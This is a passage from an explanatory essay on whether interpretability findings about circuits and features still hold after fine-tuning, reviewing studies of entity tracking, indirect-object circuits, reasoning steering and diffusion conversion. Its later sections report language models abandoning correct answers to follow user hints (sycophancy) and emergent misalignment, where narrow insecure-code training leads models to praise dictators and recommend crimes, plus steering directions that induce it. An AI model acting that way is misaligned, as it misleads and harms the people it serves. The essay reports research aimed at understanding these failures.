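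The dictionary is the same at every token, but researchers have to assume that each feature also keeps its meaning. They usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A label based on short texts could fail in a long conversation, as the factuality label did. Kozlowski and colleagues tested a truth probe built from eight such features, and its ratings of disputed claims also shifted with the political role. Its accuracy on ordinary facts fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative role, while the other probes stayed accurate.

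Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts what it can of each activation from the earlier text and uses sparse features only for the rest. Others have changed the timescale of the features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a span of text, such as one speaker's turn, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets each feature's activity persist for its own length of time. A longer-lasting feature doesn't necessarily have a more stable meaning. But if one of these features reliably indicated which role the model was playing, researchers could check whether a truth probe's errors depend on that role, and so learn when to trust the probe.

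## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it is more like learning or development than like hunger, which doesn't change a worm's synapses. The argument against static explanations applies only to systems with fixed wiring, so it doesn't apply to fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could still have effects like those of a neuromodulator. If a model already has a circuit for some behaviour, a small change in the weights might alter when the model uses that circuit but not how the circuit works. As with gating, an explanation of the circuit would then need only a new condition for when the model uses it.

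### Stronger circuits, new triggers and new circuits

Suppose a circuit adds u(x)·f(x) to a model's answer on prompt x, where f(x) is what the circuit computes and u(x) is how strongly the model uses it. Before fine-tuning, u is 1 for plain text and 0.1 for chats. Fine-tuning could raise u for plain text to 2, strengthening the circuit where the model already used it. It could raise u for chats to 1, so that the model uses the circuit as strongly there as it did for plain text. Or it could build a new circuit that computes something no existing circuit does.

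If fine-tuning strengthened a circuit, its original parts should still do most of the task when researchers run them alone in the fine-tuned model. Each part should also pass on the same kind of information as before.

If fine-tuning changed what activates an existing circuit, the original model should show the behaviour when researchers activate that circuit another way, such as with a different prompt format or a steering vector. Ablating the same components should remove the behaviour from both models.

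Showing that fine-tuning has created a new circuit is harder. If it has, the old circuit should fail to produce the behaviour when run alone, ablating the old circuit should do little harm, and no prompt or steering vector should produce the behaviour in the original model. But researchers can't try every prompt and vector, so they may have missed one that works.

### Old abilities that survive

Some early evidence came from small models whose abilities researchers had chosen. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model seems to have learned to count the a's and add one, which gave the right answer on these strings. It failed on strings without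 this pattern, and when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it went back to counting a's. They call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability.

They also took models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. In two versions, this reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of training to include twists again, the share was 56% in one and 44% in the other. A model whose original training included no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31%.

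Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old ability. In a model with a counting circuit the researchers had programmed directly, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate on strings without the pattern changed which letter the model attended to.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The model read a list of the contents of seven boxes and then had to name what was in one of them. A circuit of 72 attention heads did this by passing along the right object's position in the list and then fetching the object. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. In two models fine-tuned this way, the original 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72%, better than the whole original model.

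The heads also kept their roles. When Prakash and colleagues copied position information from one prompt into another, the models named the object at the copied position both before and after fine-tuning. Copying the output of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into the original raised the original's accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, but the circuit also grew. A new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones. The old explanation was still correct about the heads it covered, but it left out more than half of the new circuit.

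### Training a circuit to give the wrong answer

Training Llama on arithmetic did not reward it for tracking boxes differently. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) tested what happens when training rewards the opposite of what a circuit does. It used GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which favours "Mary" over the repeated name "John".

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct sentences. The score for the right name minus the score for the repeated one rose from about 3.5 to 11.6 after three passes through the data, and to 26.8 after 100. Most of the increase came from the original heads. The newly recruited parts contributed 2.2 of the circuit's total of 11.5 at three passes, and only 0.4 of 26.7 at 100. One backup head, which normally matters mainly when the name movers fail, began to act as a name mover all the time.

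The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the average score was −11.1, a strong preference for the repeated name. A name mover that had promoted the right name now promoted the repeated one. The negative heads, which normally work against the name movers, had also reversed and so still opposed them. The heads that had directed the name movers away from the repeated name now had little effect.

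Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the training altered existing mechanisms and added no new ones. That is true at a general level, because the name movers still promote a name and the negative heads still oppose them. But anyone who still relied on the original explanation, that the circuit finds the name that isn't repeated, would predict the wrong answer almost every time. Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

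### Changing when a model uses a circuit

The best evidence for a change of trigger comes from a fault in language models, which often abandon a correct answer if the user writes something like "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that training on human ratings causes this, because people like to be agreed with.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the attention heads involved when a model gives in to a misleading hint already exist in the base model, before any fine-tuning. In three models, they reset eight heads to the values they would have had without the hint, which restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases. Resetting random heads did so in at most 8%. Giving a fine-tuned model the base model's query and output weights for heads of this kind barely changed how often it gave in. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language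 models* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of a Llama model and also concluded that fine-tuning doesn't create the mechanism from scratch.

Fine-tuning did change the settings in which the heads had an effect. Most of the base models followed hints in plain text but seldom in chats. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none of which contained hints. In chats, it followed hints at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the resulting errors.

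Text alone, with no change to the weights, had part of the same effect. With eight ordinary chat turns before each question, the base model chose the hinted answer 69% of the time instead of 22%. In a related test, the same text without the chat roles had no such effect. So a prompt and fine-tuning can both bring the same attention heads into use, which is close to gating.

Some of the increase may have occurred because the 200 examples taught the model to answer questions in a chat, which made its existing habit of following hints measurable. The base models could rarely answer multiple-choice questions correctly in chat format, so they gave few correct answers that a hint could change.

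Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether the same is true of a useful ability. They compared base models with versions trained to reason step by step, and built a hybrid of each pair. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two would choose different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then add a steering vector for that type of step to the base model. They measured

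recovery = (hybrid's accuracy − base's accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base's accuracy).

For one pair, accuracy on school maths problems was 69.5% for the base model, 97.2% for the reasoning model and 95.5% for the hybrid. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 percentage points between the base and reasoning models, or about 94%.

Recovery depended on the type of training. It averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. In these pairs, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was only 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches new ones.

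The first half of that conclusion is better supported. Steering with randomly chosen types of step reduced recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs tested, so the choice of step matters. But the reasoning model chooses each type of step after reading the whole solution so far, and making that choice could itself involve a good deal of reasoning. The low recovery for imitation-trained models could mean that they learned new steps, or only that the researchers failed to find the right vectors. Recovery was higher for the larger imitation-trained models, which is consistent with both explanations.

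### Converting a model to a different way of writing

The most drastic change came from training that altered how the model produces text. Developers can turn an ordinary model, which writes from left to right, into a masked diffusion model by training it further. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each blank.

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two masked diffusion models with the autoregressive models they came from, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, each with seven billion parameters. For four tasks, they estimated which 1,000 connections in each model were most important, using only examples that both models in a pair got right.

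On the indirect-object task, which needs only the earlier text, the Qwen pair shared about 320 of these connections. Ablating the shared ones cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of others left it at 92%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the pair shared only about 16. The average layer of the important connections also fell from 16.5 to 4.8.

Overlap alone doesn't clearly separate the tasks. The Qwen pair shared more connections on gap-filling than on the indirect-object task, even though filling a gap depends on the text on both sides of it. The change in depth is more consistent. In both pairs, the important connections moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier for Countdown and gap-filling, and slightly later for the indirect-object task. They also moved 4 to 6 layers earlier when the model had to name a year later than a given one, a task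 that needs only the earlier text.

Of all these cases, Countdown looks most like a new circuit. But Kong and colleagues mainly measured how important the connections were, which doesn't establish what those connections do. The conversion also changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text together, so they can't attribute the shift to any one of these changes.

### Emergent misalignment

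Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on almost every topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

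The code alone therefore can't explain the change. One explanation is that the model had already learned, from the text it was first trained on, to write in the voice of many kinds of character. A malicious or careless character would offer insecure code without a warning, so fine-tuning on such code makes these characters more active in general.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found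 many stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the directions responsible before doing any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code and medicine. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

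Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

### Is this a global state?

Emergent misalignment resembles the broad state that hunger produces in an animal more than any other result of fine-tuning does. It affects many behaviours at once, and a few directions can cause it. Nadaf found these directions using prompts, so prompts can also move a model along them.

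It fits the other tests for a modulator-like signal less well. The change lasts, but only because the weights now produce it whenever the model runs. A hungry worm recovers after eating, whereas a misaligned model stays misaligned until someone trains or steers it. A better comparison might be the fed flies with extra sNPF receptors, which searched for food as if they were permanently hungry. These experiments also don't establish that the directions change how the model processes other information. The directions may just make harmful content more likely.

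Other evidence suggests that a few directions don't account for the whole change. When Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about a third. Three attempts to edit them out of the weights also failed. After one of these edits, adding the same small amount of the directions to the activations brought the behaviour back as easily as before. The directions seem to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it.

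Even the success during training is ambiguous. With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so there may have been nothing to generalize. A harmless fine-tune worked normally under the same conditions, which suggests that the model could still learn other things. But Nadaf tested only one model, and in his own fine-tunes on code, training on insecure examples produced no more misaligned answers than training on educational ones.

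The new persona may not be single or coherent either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory of persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the persona will be, or whether that persona can explain everything the model does. Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this collapse from a shift towards a harmful character. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers when playing other characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse could not be the whole explanation.

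### When an old explanation still holds

A circuit explanation from before fine-tuning is most likely to still hold if the new training didn't reward a different answer on the task the circuit performs or change how the model generates text. Even then, its account of what the parts do is more reliable than its account of when the model uses them or which other parts contribute.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested how well a circuit found before fine-tuning predicts which components the training will need. They tracked circuits during the fine-tuning of two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and found that attention changed more than the MLP blocks. Important components changed even on a task where a model started with over 85% accuracy. In another experiment, training only 800 components from the original circuit worked better than training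 the whole model, but not noticeably better than training 800 random components. Choosing the components from a copy that had already been fine-tuned worked much better.

This is compatible with the findings on entity tracking. The 72 original heads still performed the same function after fine-tuning, but a developer who had allowed only those heads to change would have frozen the roughly 100 others that joined them. Chen and colleagues' measure of change also sums the differences in strength across all connections, so it can rise when a circuit only gets stronger. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for predicting the later circuit from the earlier weights. On four tasks, its predictions were closer to the circuit found after full fine-tuning than were the predictions of methods that rely on the model's current state.

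Feature labels need checking too, even if the activations look almost unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a small Gemma model with four fine-tuned versions. The raw activations had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the features a sparse autoencoder found in those activations diverged sharply as training continued.

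The most direct check is to repeat the original circuit experiments on the fine-tuned model. Copying parts between the two models can also help, but *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that a change in late layers may work only with the fine-tuned model's early layers. A failed copy therefore doesn't prove that the part is unimportant.

Checking a model's answers is not enough to show what fine-tuning changed inside it. Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on sentences that ended with a random name. After three passes through this data, the name movers could no longer copy the right name, but "Mary" was still the model's top answer for a sentence about John and Mary. It scored 21.7, against 21.4 for "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence.
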